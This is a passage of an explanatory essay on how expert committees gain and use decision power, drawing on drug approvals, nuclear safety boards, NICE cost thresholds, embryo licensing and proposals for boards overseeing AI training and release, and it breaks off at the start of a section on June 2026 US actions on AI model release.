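# Expert committees with decision power over AI: how they are designed and what makes them effective

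## Expert bodies, delegated authority and how effectiveness is judged

An expert body is a committee, board, panel or agency whose members hold their seats mainly because of what they know. Governments rely on such bodies to judge medicines, inspect nuclear reactors and set interest rates. In recent years, governments and companies have also created or proposed them for artificial intelligence. Many only advise, but some have decision power, meaning they can change what happens, either because their rulings are binding or because rejecting their advice would be too damaging to those they advise. Having this power is different from using it well, since people can follow bad advice and ignore good advice.

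Two medicines committees judged the same Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, from the American company Biogen, about thirteen months apart. Its two large trials had given conflicting results. In November 2020, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered whether the favourable trial could serve alone as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, through a faster route that accepts a substitute measure of benefit, in this case the clearing of amyloid plaque from the brain. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) notes that the agency had not asked its advisers about that ground for approval. Three of the advisers resigned. One, Aaron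 Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", as WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval* reported.

In Europe, the advisers' objections stopped the drug's approval. The European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) explained that the trial results conflicted, that nobody had established that clearing plaque helps patients, and that some brain scans suggested swelling or bleeding. Biogen asked for a re-examination, then withdrew its application in April 2022. Alzheimer Europe (2022) reported that the agency's committee had indicated that the data would not support a positive opinion.

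Yet neither committee had the right to decide. FDA leaders make the final decision in the United States, and the European Commission makes it in the European Union.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A person who has the right to decide but lacks the information to use it has formal authority without real authority.

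Suppose a minister must approve or refuse every new frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Forty applications arrive in a year, each with thousands of pages of test results. The minister has time to master four, and a committee of specialists masters thirty-six. The minister decides the cases they understand according to their own preference. When only the committee understands a case, the minister does best to follow its recommendation, provided the two want roughly similar things, because a guess could turn out much worse.

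In Aghion and Tirole's notation, E is the chance that the superior (here, a minister) is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate (here, an expert committee) is. If the two chances are independent, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e. With E at 0.1 and e at 0.9, the committee decides 81 per cent of cases and the minister 10 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. If the minister gains a technical staff that raises E to 0.6, the committee's share falls to 36 per cent without any change in the law.

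In the model, a superior who checks everything also leaves the subordinate little reason to work hard. The subordinate's gain from a little more effort to become informed is proportional to (1 − E)b, where b is what it gains from getting its preferred choice. Giving the subordinate the formal right to decide strengthens its incentive but reduces the superior's control. Overload, urgency and having several superiors all shift real authority to the subordinate, even when the superior keeps the formal right.

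The European medicines system fits the model closely. Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, found that no Commission proposal up to May 2001 had departed from the expert committee's opinion. A second committee, of member-state officials, could have blocked a decision. It rejected none of 262, and passed 253 of them by written procedure, in which a proposal goes through unless a state objects within thirty days. An average application ran to about 250,000 pages, and the Commission had no scientific staff of its own to check the expert committee's work. The rules also discouraged departures, because the Commission had to justify them and had to send back an opinion it doubted rather than rewrite it. The FDA, by contrast, writes the questions that its advisers answer and employs its own reviewers, so it can form a separate view.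 With aducanumab, its leaders even set aside an unfavourable review by the agency's own statisticians.

An expert committee with real authority of the European kind keeps it only while the body with the formal right to decide does not use that right. In January 2025 the Commission declined to adopt the committee's favourable opinion on another Alzheimer's drug, lecanemab, and told the agency to examine new safety data (Moran, 2025, *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator*). Member states then failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorisation, first in the regular committee and again on appeal (Alzheimer's Disease International, *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab*). The Commission eventually authorised the drug, after some months in which the outcome was uncertain.

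### Decisions about AI that a body might control

Drug regulators use most of their power at one point, before a drug is sold. A regulator could block an AI model at more points. An expert body might decide whether a developer may begin a training run above a certain size, or must halt one that produces alarming results. It might also control internal use, since a company can use a model for its own software and research before the public sees it. Control over release is the closest to drug approval, but a company can release a model in more than one way. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

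After a model is released, an expert body might restrict who can use it, for what purposes and with what safeguards. It might also order the model's withdrawal, which is feasible if the model is only on a company's servers but nearly impossible once thousands of people have copied its weights.

Someone also has to write the rules for each of these decisions, including the size of training run that requires permission, the tests a model must take and the result that counts as failure. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) treats the thresholds for a comprehensive risk evaluation as complex enough to delegate, though to AI systems under human supervision. A panel that sets the threshold but decides no cases may have more influence than one that decides every case under criteria a company chose.

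### Why governments delegate, and what can go wrong

Delegation is the transfer of a decision from a legislature, government or company to another body. The usual explanation is that politicians lack the knowledge to write detailed technical policy or to adapt it as conditions change. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, thought this explanation incomplete, because elected politicians design very detailed tax policy and a ministry that lacks knowledge can hire consultants. Politicians may also delegate to save time or to avoid blame, but he doubted that either motive could explain why European governments had begun to create many independent regulators after seldom doing so before.

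His own answer was credible commitment. A majority cannot bind the next one, so any promise that runs past an election is weak, and the people who would rely on it know this. American utilities faced this problem in the nineteenth century. Cities regulated them, and once a company had paid for its pipes or tracks, a city could force prices below cost. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions. According to one historical account, they did so because investors would otherwise have stayed away.

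The two reasons call for different kinds of body. A delegate chosen for expertise should decide as the principal (the person or institution that delegates) would have decided with the same knowledge, so close supervision makes sense. But a delegate chosen for commitment must be free to decide differently when the principal is tempted to break the promise. Gehring and Krapohl compare this second arrangement to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In AI, a government might promise to keep unsafe models off the market, then find that the model that fails the test belongs to the country's most valuable company. A panel that the minister can overrule without consequence supplies knowledge but does little to make the promise believable.

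Legislators do not fully follow this logic. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints on the delegate were more strongly associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency.

Either way the principal takes a risk. The delegate knows more than its supervisors, and it may drift towards its own purposes or fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, which is known as capture. Capture can happen without bribery. Drug producers are few and organised while patients are many and scattered, so a regulator hears more from the producers. The law can add to this imbalance. Gehring and Krapohl observe that a company can easily challenge a refused licence in the European courts, whereas a patient or doctor who thinks an approval unsafe can seldom show the direct and individual concern that the courts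 require. A committee worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to fear refusing a licence than granting one. Heidebrink and Paulson report that an eighteen-month congressional investigation called the FDA's process in the aducanumab case "rife with irregularities" and criticised an unusual degree of collaboration with Biogen.

Principals can respond by appointing members, setting the budget, prescribing procedures or taking powers back, but each of these can also bring short-term politics back into the decision. Majone argued for strengthening accountability through published reasons, hearings and judicial review rather than weakening independence. He also pointed out that elected principals cannot transfer their legitimacy along with their powers to an unelected body, a problem that no procedure fully removes.

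### Four measures of success

An expert body's effectiveness is the difference it makes to decisions and outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people instead judge a body by whether decision-makers followed its advice, whether outcomes improved, whether it survived, and whether the public accepted its work.

The easiest way to measure an advisory committee's effectiveness is to count how often the agency follows its advice. Joseph Daval and colleagues, in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), compared 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions and found agreement in 88 per cent of cases. That figure probably overstates the committees' influence. The FDA approved new drugs in 97 per cent of cases where advisers favoured them, but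 also in a third of cases where advisers opposed them. Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because the agency's own reviewers would often have reached the same conclusion from the same data.

The FDA also chose when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. An agency can follow nearly all the advice it receives while seeking less of it. In 2025 the FDA also followed the advice less consistently, going against three of seven votes, according to an investment bank's count in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish much, but the bank's analysts also reported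 a decision to phase out meetings on individual drugs.

The measures of effectiveness give different results for the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, scientific advisers pressed for mass vaccination. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who sat on two of the advisory committees, recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he insisted on vaccinating people at once rather than only stockpiling the vaccine. The government followed this advice, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The virus never turned up outside Fort Dix. Early surveillance suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, and officials suspended the programme after ten weeks. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting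 loss of public confidence.

The advisers got what they recommended, but the program caused harm without benefit and the public turned against it. It is harder to say whether the advisers had judged badly. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* argues that if the virus had spread, the protection from the vaccine would have far outweighed its small risk. Judging the advisers by the outcome therefore risks mistaking bad luck for bad judgement.

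A committee's survival can also be a misleading sign of its effectiveness. The US government's standing vaccine panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, was still operating decades after the 1976 affair. It kept its name, but in 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired its 17 members and appointed vaccine sceptics, according to CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*. A court blocked the changes to childhood vaccine policy in March 2026, and the government was seeking a faster appeal that June, as the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) records.

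The aducanumab case was the opposite of swine flu. The FDA rejected its advisers' advice, but their view of the drug largely prevailed. The Cleveland Clinic, Mass General Brigham and other health systems declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen's study of the drug in ordinary practice had enrolled 29 people when the company ended it. How much the advisers' vote contributed is unclear, because hospitals and Medicare weighed the evidence for themselves.

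### What past cases can show

Much of what we know about expert bodies comes from cases like these, which are weak evidence because famous cases are not a random sample. People remember committees that preceded a disaster, a triumph or a scandal, while historians have little to write about a panel that made a hundred sound but dull rulings. If swine flu had spread in 1976, the same advisers with the same reasoning might now be a standard example of foresight.

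Several features also change at once from case to case. Aducanumab comes about as close to a controlled comparison as any historical case, because two committees reviewed the same drug and the same pair of trials. But the European members came mostly from national drug regulators, and the Americans from outside the FDA. The European committee also worked for a Commission with no scientists of its own, and the two committees followed different procedures and answered different questions. Any or all of these differences could explain the different results.

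Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* compares AI with early nuclear research, genetic engineering and the polygraph, though it concedes that no historical case is a perfect analogy. It also shows that the lesson drawn from a case depends heavily on the period covered. The essay follows events for two years after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering and finds that the meeting was a small part of a much wider public negotiation, whereas many accounts treat it as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

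Individual cases are more useful for refuting general claims and showing how an arrangement works than for predicting results elsewhere. The European medicines record is enough to disprove the idea that a body needs the formal right to decide before it can control decisions, but it doesn't show how often the same arrangement would succeed in other settings. Predicting that is harder for AI for at least three reasons: the technology changes faster than most earlier ones, a few companies hold much of the expertise needed to judge it, and a trained model can cross a border as easily as any other computer file.

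## From advice to binding decisions

One way to measure an expert body's formal authority is by what the recipient must do to reject its advice. A president can ignore a committee's report, whereas a company that objects to a regulator's ruling may have to go to court. In between, the recipient may have to respond to the advice publicly, or the advice may take effect unless someone acts to stop it.

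| Kind of authority | What the recipient must do to say no | What happens if the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | Nothing | The recipient's own plans go ahead |
| Advice with a duty to respond | Refuse in writing, with reasons, by a deadline | The recipient breaks a rule, but its existing practice continues |
| Advice that sets the default | Take a formal step to block, delay or replace it | The advice takes effect |
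| Binding decision | Win an appeal or get the law changed | The decision stands |

A committee's real authority can be greater or smaller than these formal rules suggest. For example, the European medicines committee only gave advice, but the Commission followed it for years, partly because the Commission had to justify not following it.

### Plain advice and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began secretly debating whether to respond by developing a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". The question went first to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons work, which asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Congress had provided for this panel of nine scientists and engineers in 1946. Its chair was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory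 at Los Alamos, and its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant.

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) lists the officials they consulted, among them the counsellor of the State Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected mainly that its destructive power had no limit and that it would mostly kill civilians. Six signed an annex by Conant saying that the bomb should never be produced. Fermi and Rabi wrote separately that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say so publicly.

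Under questioning in 1954, Oppenheimer conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He thus abandoned the reading, common in later accounts, that the committee opposed only a crash programme.

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, when he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He was not required to reply to the committee and did not. The committee advised the commissioners rather than Truman himself. They disagreed among themselves and told him, in a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman then asked the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman for a recommendation, and by that stage the scientists' report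 was one of many papers on the question.

The subject of the advice also weakened it. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, and that forgoing it meant choosing to become a second-class power. The committee replied that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. That may have been right, but it was a judgement about strategy and Soviet intentions, where physicists had no obvious advantage over generals and diplomats. Because the debate was secret, the committee could not appeal to the public. It met again in early December, and Oppenheimer reported that no member wished to change position, but this did not affect the outcome.

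It is much harder to say whether the advice was good. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Oppenheimer changed his mind after the physicist Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb could be built, largely because he had come to think a Soviet one was inevitable. But nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded to an American offer of restraint, since the United States never made one. Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb was one of the subjects of the 1954 hearing, after which the Commission refused to restore his security clearance.

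### A duty to respond

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) also advises on American nuclear weapons work, but the law makes its advice awkward to refuse. It oversees safety at about 100 facilities that belong to the Department of Energy, which both operates and regulates them. By the late 1980s, the Chernobyl accident and a series of revelations about ageing, contaminated weapons plants had damaged trust in this arrangement. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history, Offenhauer (2009) describes the board, which Congress created in 1988, as a compromise. Many policymakers feared that a full regulator would impose so much cost and delay that it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Congress therefore gave the board no power to make rules or impose penalties, but required the secretary of energy to respond to its advice.

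The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) runs as follows:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation with its findings and data. The secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe what the department will do. The board can allow up to 45 more days. The secretary must publish this reply too.
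4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to six committees of Congress.
5. For anything the secretary accepts, the department must send the board a plan within 90 days and complete it within a further year, or explain the delay to the same committees.

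If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it sends its recommendation to the president, who must decide on it and explain the decision to Congress. The secretary can report to the president and Congress that an accepted measure is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would interfere with the required weapons stockpile. The published versions omit classified information.

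A secretary who disagrees with the board must refuse twice and then defend the refusal to the legislators who control the department's budget, while agreeing takes only one letter. The draft stage, which Congress added only in 2013, gives the department a chance to correct errors, but it also lets the two sides settle their differences before the public sees the recommendation.

Offenhauer found that the secretaries of energy accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first twenty years. She credits the response procedure and the standing of the first members, who had decades of experience in nuclear engineering and management. However, a perfect acceptance rate is a slightly ambiguous sign that the arrangement worked well. DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations* explains that the law requires the board to consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible. A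 board that wants to keep its record also has some reason to recommend only what the secretary will accept.

The department ended this perfect record when it rejected the board's 2019 recommendation for better protection against a large release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reported that the board feared the rejection was about jurisdiction. A release would mostly harm the department's own employees and contractors, and the two agencies disagreed about whether the board's recommendations could cover them.

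Acceptance has not guaranteed action either. The secretary accepted a recommendation on the department's nuclear safety rules in 2021. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), presented by a department official in April 2026, still listed it as a continuing priority. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) reported that the department still owed work under its plan for carrying out the recommendation. Over the previous six months, the department had answered three of the board's formal requests for reports but met none of its outstanding commitments to carry out recommendations. It had also explicitly refused eight requests for access to information or meetings, including some meetings that the board's staff had attended for years. The board called these the most significant access problems in its history.

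By then most of the board's seats were empty. The law provides for five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and three make a quorum. All five seats were last full in 2017, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The board had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left two members, as the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) recorded. One of them finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Arms Control Association complained in *Virtual Briefing* (2026), a notice for a November 2026 event, that the White House had failed to nominate the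 required number of members.

An earlier reform made the shortage worse. Reviews in 2018 had found the members so divided that the board barely functioned, and Congress responded by barring members from staying on after their terms expired unless they were needed to preserve a quorum. That exception no longer applies once the quorum is lost. Each five-year term also starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so the newest member had lost almost two years of her term before she was sworn in.

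The missing members matter because the duty to respond applies to formal recommendations, and the board issued its last one in January 2024. Officials told GAO that without a quorum the board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. After a year without a quorum, the board can offer essentially only non-binding advice. It reached that point in January 2026, although the response procedure had not changed.

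The vacancies may not have caused the department's silence. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the board's status did not affect their daily dealings with it, and the usual flow is more than 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson's slides. The department was also trying to produce weapons faster and rewriting its safety rules, so it would have had reasons to keep even a fully staffed board at a distance. But the statute has a weakness regardless of vacancies, because it specifies what a secretary must do to refuse a recommendation but sets no penalty for not replying. The board's remedy is to tell Congress and the public, which works only if they react. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported the refusals at the Nevada nuclear site to local readers in late November, more than four months after the board's letter.

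### Why the FDA's agreement with its advisers proves little

The FDA's advisory committees only give advice. The agency can depart from a committee's vote without any special step, but it usually follows it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did, and found disagreement in 22 per cent of cases. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA took the more restrictive course. Daval and colleagues found disagreement only about half as often. In their study, by contrast, the FDA was much more likely to approve a new drug against a committee's advice than to refuse one the committee had supported.

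The two results are less contradictory than they look, because they come from different samples and counting methods. Timing could explain part of the gap. Suppose a committee favours a drug, but the FDA refuses it, asks for another trial and approves it three years later. A researcher who looks at the FDA's first decision will record a disagreement, while one who looks at the final one will record an agreement.

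Neither study can show how often a vote changed the FDA's decision. If a committee and an agency each favoured 70 per cent of applications, choosing independently and at random, they would both say yes 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They would therefore agree in 58 per cent of cases with no influence at all. In practice, committees and agency reviewers read the same trial data, which pushes agreement much higher. Better evidence would come from cases in which the FDA's staff leaned one way before the meeting, the committee voted the other way, and the agency then followed the committee. The agency publishes its staff's briefing documents before meetings, so researchers could look for such cases.

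The FDA also bypassed its committees on some questions in 2025. In March it cancelled its vaccine advisers' meeting on the next season's influenza strains and chose the strains without them. In July it discussed hormone treatment for the menopause with a panel of invited experts, outside the standing committee system, and in November it announced that it would remove the most prominent safety warnings from the treatments. The change may well have been justified, since many doctors had long thought the warnings too broad. But when an agency picks the experts for a particular question, their agreement with its decision is even weaker evidence that they influenced it than a committee vote would be.

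### Advice that takes effect by default

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the public health service. Since 2002, the health service in England has had to make available any drug that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, normally within three months. The recommendation needs no further approval, and health service managers cannot refuse to pay because they think the money would do more good elsewhere. For very expensive treatments, the service can ask NICE for more time, but it must still introduce them.

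A negative appraisal has less legal force because the health service is still allowed to pay for the drug, though it seldom does. In 2011 the government got around unpopular refusals by setting up a Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for many cancer drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet appraised. Ministers did not have to overrule any appraisals, but they had to find separate money and defend spending it.

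NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and two years at half of full health also count as one. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live four years at a quality of 0.6, which gives 2.4 QALYs, at a cost of £10,000. A new drug gives them five years at 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, and costs £45,200. Leaving aside the discount that NICE applies to future years, the calculation is:

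(£45,200 − £10,000) ÷ (3.5 − 2.4) = £35,200 ÷ 1.1 = £32,000 per QALY gained

For about two decades, NICE's usual threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, with exceptions for cases such as very rare diseases. At £32,000 per QALY, NICE would probably reject this drug unless the manufacturer cut the price by £2,200 per patient, which would bring the figure down to £30,000. Manufacturers often offer such discounts because NICE might otherwise refuse the drug.

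In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026, as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices and tariffs. The same drug now falls inside the range at its original price, even if the committee judges the evidence exactly as before. The manufacturer could raise the price by £3,300 per patient and stay within the range.

NICE had previously set its own threshold. Alongside the deal, the government proposed a new power for ministers to direct NICE on the threshold, while leaving individual appraisals to its committees. One argument for this division is that elected politicians have a better claim than health economists to decide how much the country should pay for a year of healthy life, because that is a question about values and taxes. The objection is that ministers chose the new figure in a trade negotiation, where the gains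 to exporters were easier to see than the losses to other patients.

Those losses could be large. *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold* (Claxton et al., 2015) estimated that the health service gained an extra QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent at the margin. If that is right, the £35,200 spent on each patient taking the new drug would have bought about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere, compared with the 1.1 the drug delivers. Other economists dispute the estimate, which depends on linking local spending to death rates, but the possibility makes it harder to call NICE a simple success. Its recommendations have unusual power because the service must fund them, and for the same reason a threshold set too high takes care away from patients who do not appear in any appraisal.

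### Binding decisions

The recipient of a binding decision must obey it unless an appeal, a court or a new law changes it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, can make such decisions, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at weapons plants, cannot. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers which model would suit a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist. She proposes choosing the members of its oversight board as the DNFSB's are chosen, with presidential nomination, Senate confirmation and a legal requirement of expertise. She does not copy the DNFSB's level of authority, because the energy secretary can reject its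 recommendations.

The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would decide whether the project may train a large model at each new level of computing power, and whether it may use a trained model internally for specified kinds of research. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Before each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it may become possible to train very advanced systems before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses are likely.

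The required vote also changes the effect of vacancies. When the DNFSB lost its members, the weapons plants kept running and the department had fewer recommendations to answer. If the AGI project needed a positive vote to continue, it would stop when the board lacked a quorum, and a president who wanted it to proceed would have to nominate members. But the president would also have more reason to control the board, and might nominate people who could be relied on to vote yes. The president might instead ask Congress to repeal the requirement.

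Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy, including negotiations with rival countries, to others. She admits that the two are not sharply separated, because fear of falling behind a rival can affect how much technical risk people will accept. The hydrogen bomb committee faced the same difficulty in 1949. Its members could estimate the odds that the weapon would work, but their case against building it depended on what they expected the Soviet Union to do. With a binding vote, they could have stopped the programme based on that expectation, even though they had no special expertise in Soviet intentions.

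## The power to refuse permission

A board that must vote yes before work can continue is a licensing body. Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until the board permits it, so not deciding has the same effect as refusing. Delay therefore hurts the applicant rather than the board, and the applicant has to produce the evidence for approval. A ban is stricter, since no evidence can make the activity lawful. Under liability, anyone may go ahead without permission, but a court can make them pay afterwards if someone is harmed and can prove who caused it.

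American drug law moved to full licensing in two steps. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug sixty days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application for the sedative thalidomide in September 1960, thought the safety evidence was poor. She held the drug back by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

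### The Fermi reactor and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of engineers and scientists, has advised America's civilian nuclear regulators since 1953, but it has never had the power to issue or refuse a licence. The Atomic Energy Commission held that power until 1975, when it passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a permit to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, a type designed to make more fuel than it burns. The core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier, and nobody could fully explain why. In June the committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering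 the public.

The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was eager for private companies to build reactors. The commission kept the committee's report confidential, and Congress learned of it only because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned it in testimony. On 4 August the commission granted the construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied for an operating licence.

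Trade unions challenged the permit but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. An AI regulator that licensed only the release of AI systems would face the same difficulty, because the developer would already have paid for training by the time of release.

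Congress had responded to the dispute in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and made the committee's reports public. The commission could still overrule the committee, but the public could now see when it did. The same act capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Because operators then had less to fear from lawsuits, keeping them careful depended more on licensing.

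The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. Three years later a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and released no dangerous amount of radioactivity outside the plant. It partly supports the committee's doubts about the technology but does not show that the commission was wrong to allow the site.

A licence applicant can also lose when the experts disagree. In 1964 Pacific Gas and Electric was planning a reactor at Bodega Bay, very close to California's San Andreas fault. The committee judged that the reactor could operate safely, but the commission's staff disagreed, and the company withdrew within days. If the company had been free to build unless someone stopped it, the same disagreement might well have worked in its favour.

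In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". He also told the commission to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants. Narrower reviews make some sense for repeat copies of a familiar design. But a president cannot repeal the 1957 requirement by order, so the committee must still review each application, with fewer people and perhaps less thoroughly. The fee cap also moves part of the cost of delay from the applicant to the regulator.

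### Embryo research in Britain

Britain has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991 through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Creating or keeping a human embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The authority's committees decide individual applications. Before they license a research project, they must be satisfied that it serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding infertility, and that it needs embryos. An applicant who loses can appeal to a separate committee, and then to the High Court on points of law.

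The authority cannot permit some things at all, such as keeping an embryo beyond fourteen days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's axis) if that comes sooner. Breaking this limit carries up to ten years in prison. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into law. Elected politicians therefore decided the most divisive moral question, leaving the authority with questions that evidence could help to answer. The limit barely restricted scientists for decades, because nobody managed to grow an embryo for as long as thirteen days until 2016.

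Mitochondrial donation shows how the authority handles a new treatment. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause fatal disease in a woman's children. Doctors can avoid most of the faulty DNA by moving the nuclear material from her fertilised egg into a donor's. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, but a clinic needs a licence from the authority to offer it and separate approval for each patient. The authority licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. Before approving a patient, the authority considers whether her children would face a significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. It also expects the clinic to show that the simpler method of testing embryos and choosing a healthy one is unsuitable.

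By July 2025 the authority had approved 35 patients. That month the Newcastle team reported that 22 women had begun the treatment and eight babies had been born, all developing normally. The newborns' share of faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, well below the level that usually causes disease. These are good results, but the children are too few and too young to show much about long-term effects, and nobody knows whether looser rules would have done any harm. The caution also made patients wait, which left some of them less time to have children.

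Since 2015, the US Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications for treatments that alter embryos in this way. This is a ban in practice, although the law still has the form of a licensing system.

The British method relies on approving patients one at a time, so that the authority can stop if the first children fall ill. Releasing an AI model to everyone at once allows no such pause, although releasing it in stages, starting with a few customers, comes closer.

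### The US interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government in effect required two companies to get permission before releasing an AI model, although no statute imposed such a requirement. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for government agencies to examine powerful models before release. A week later the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

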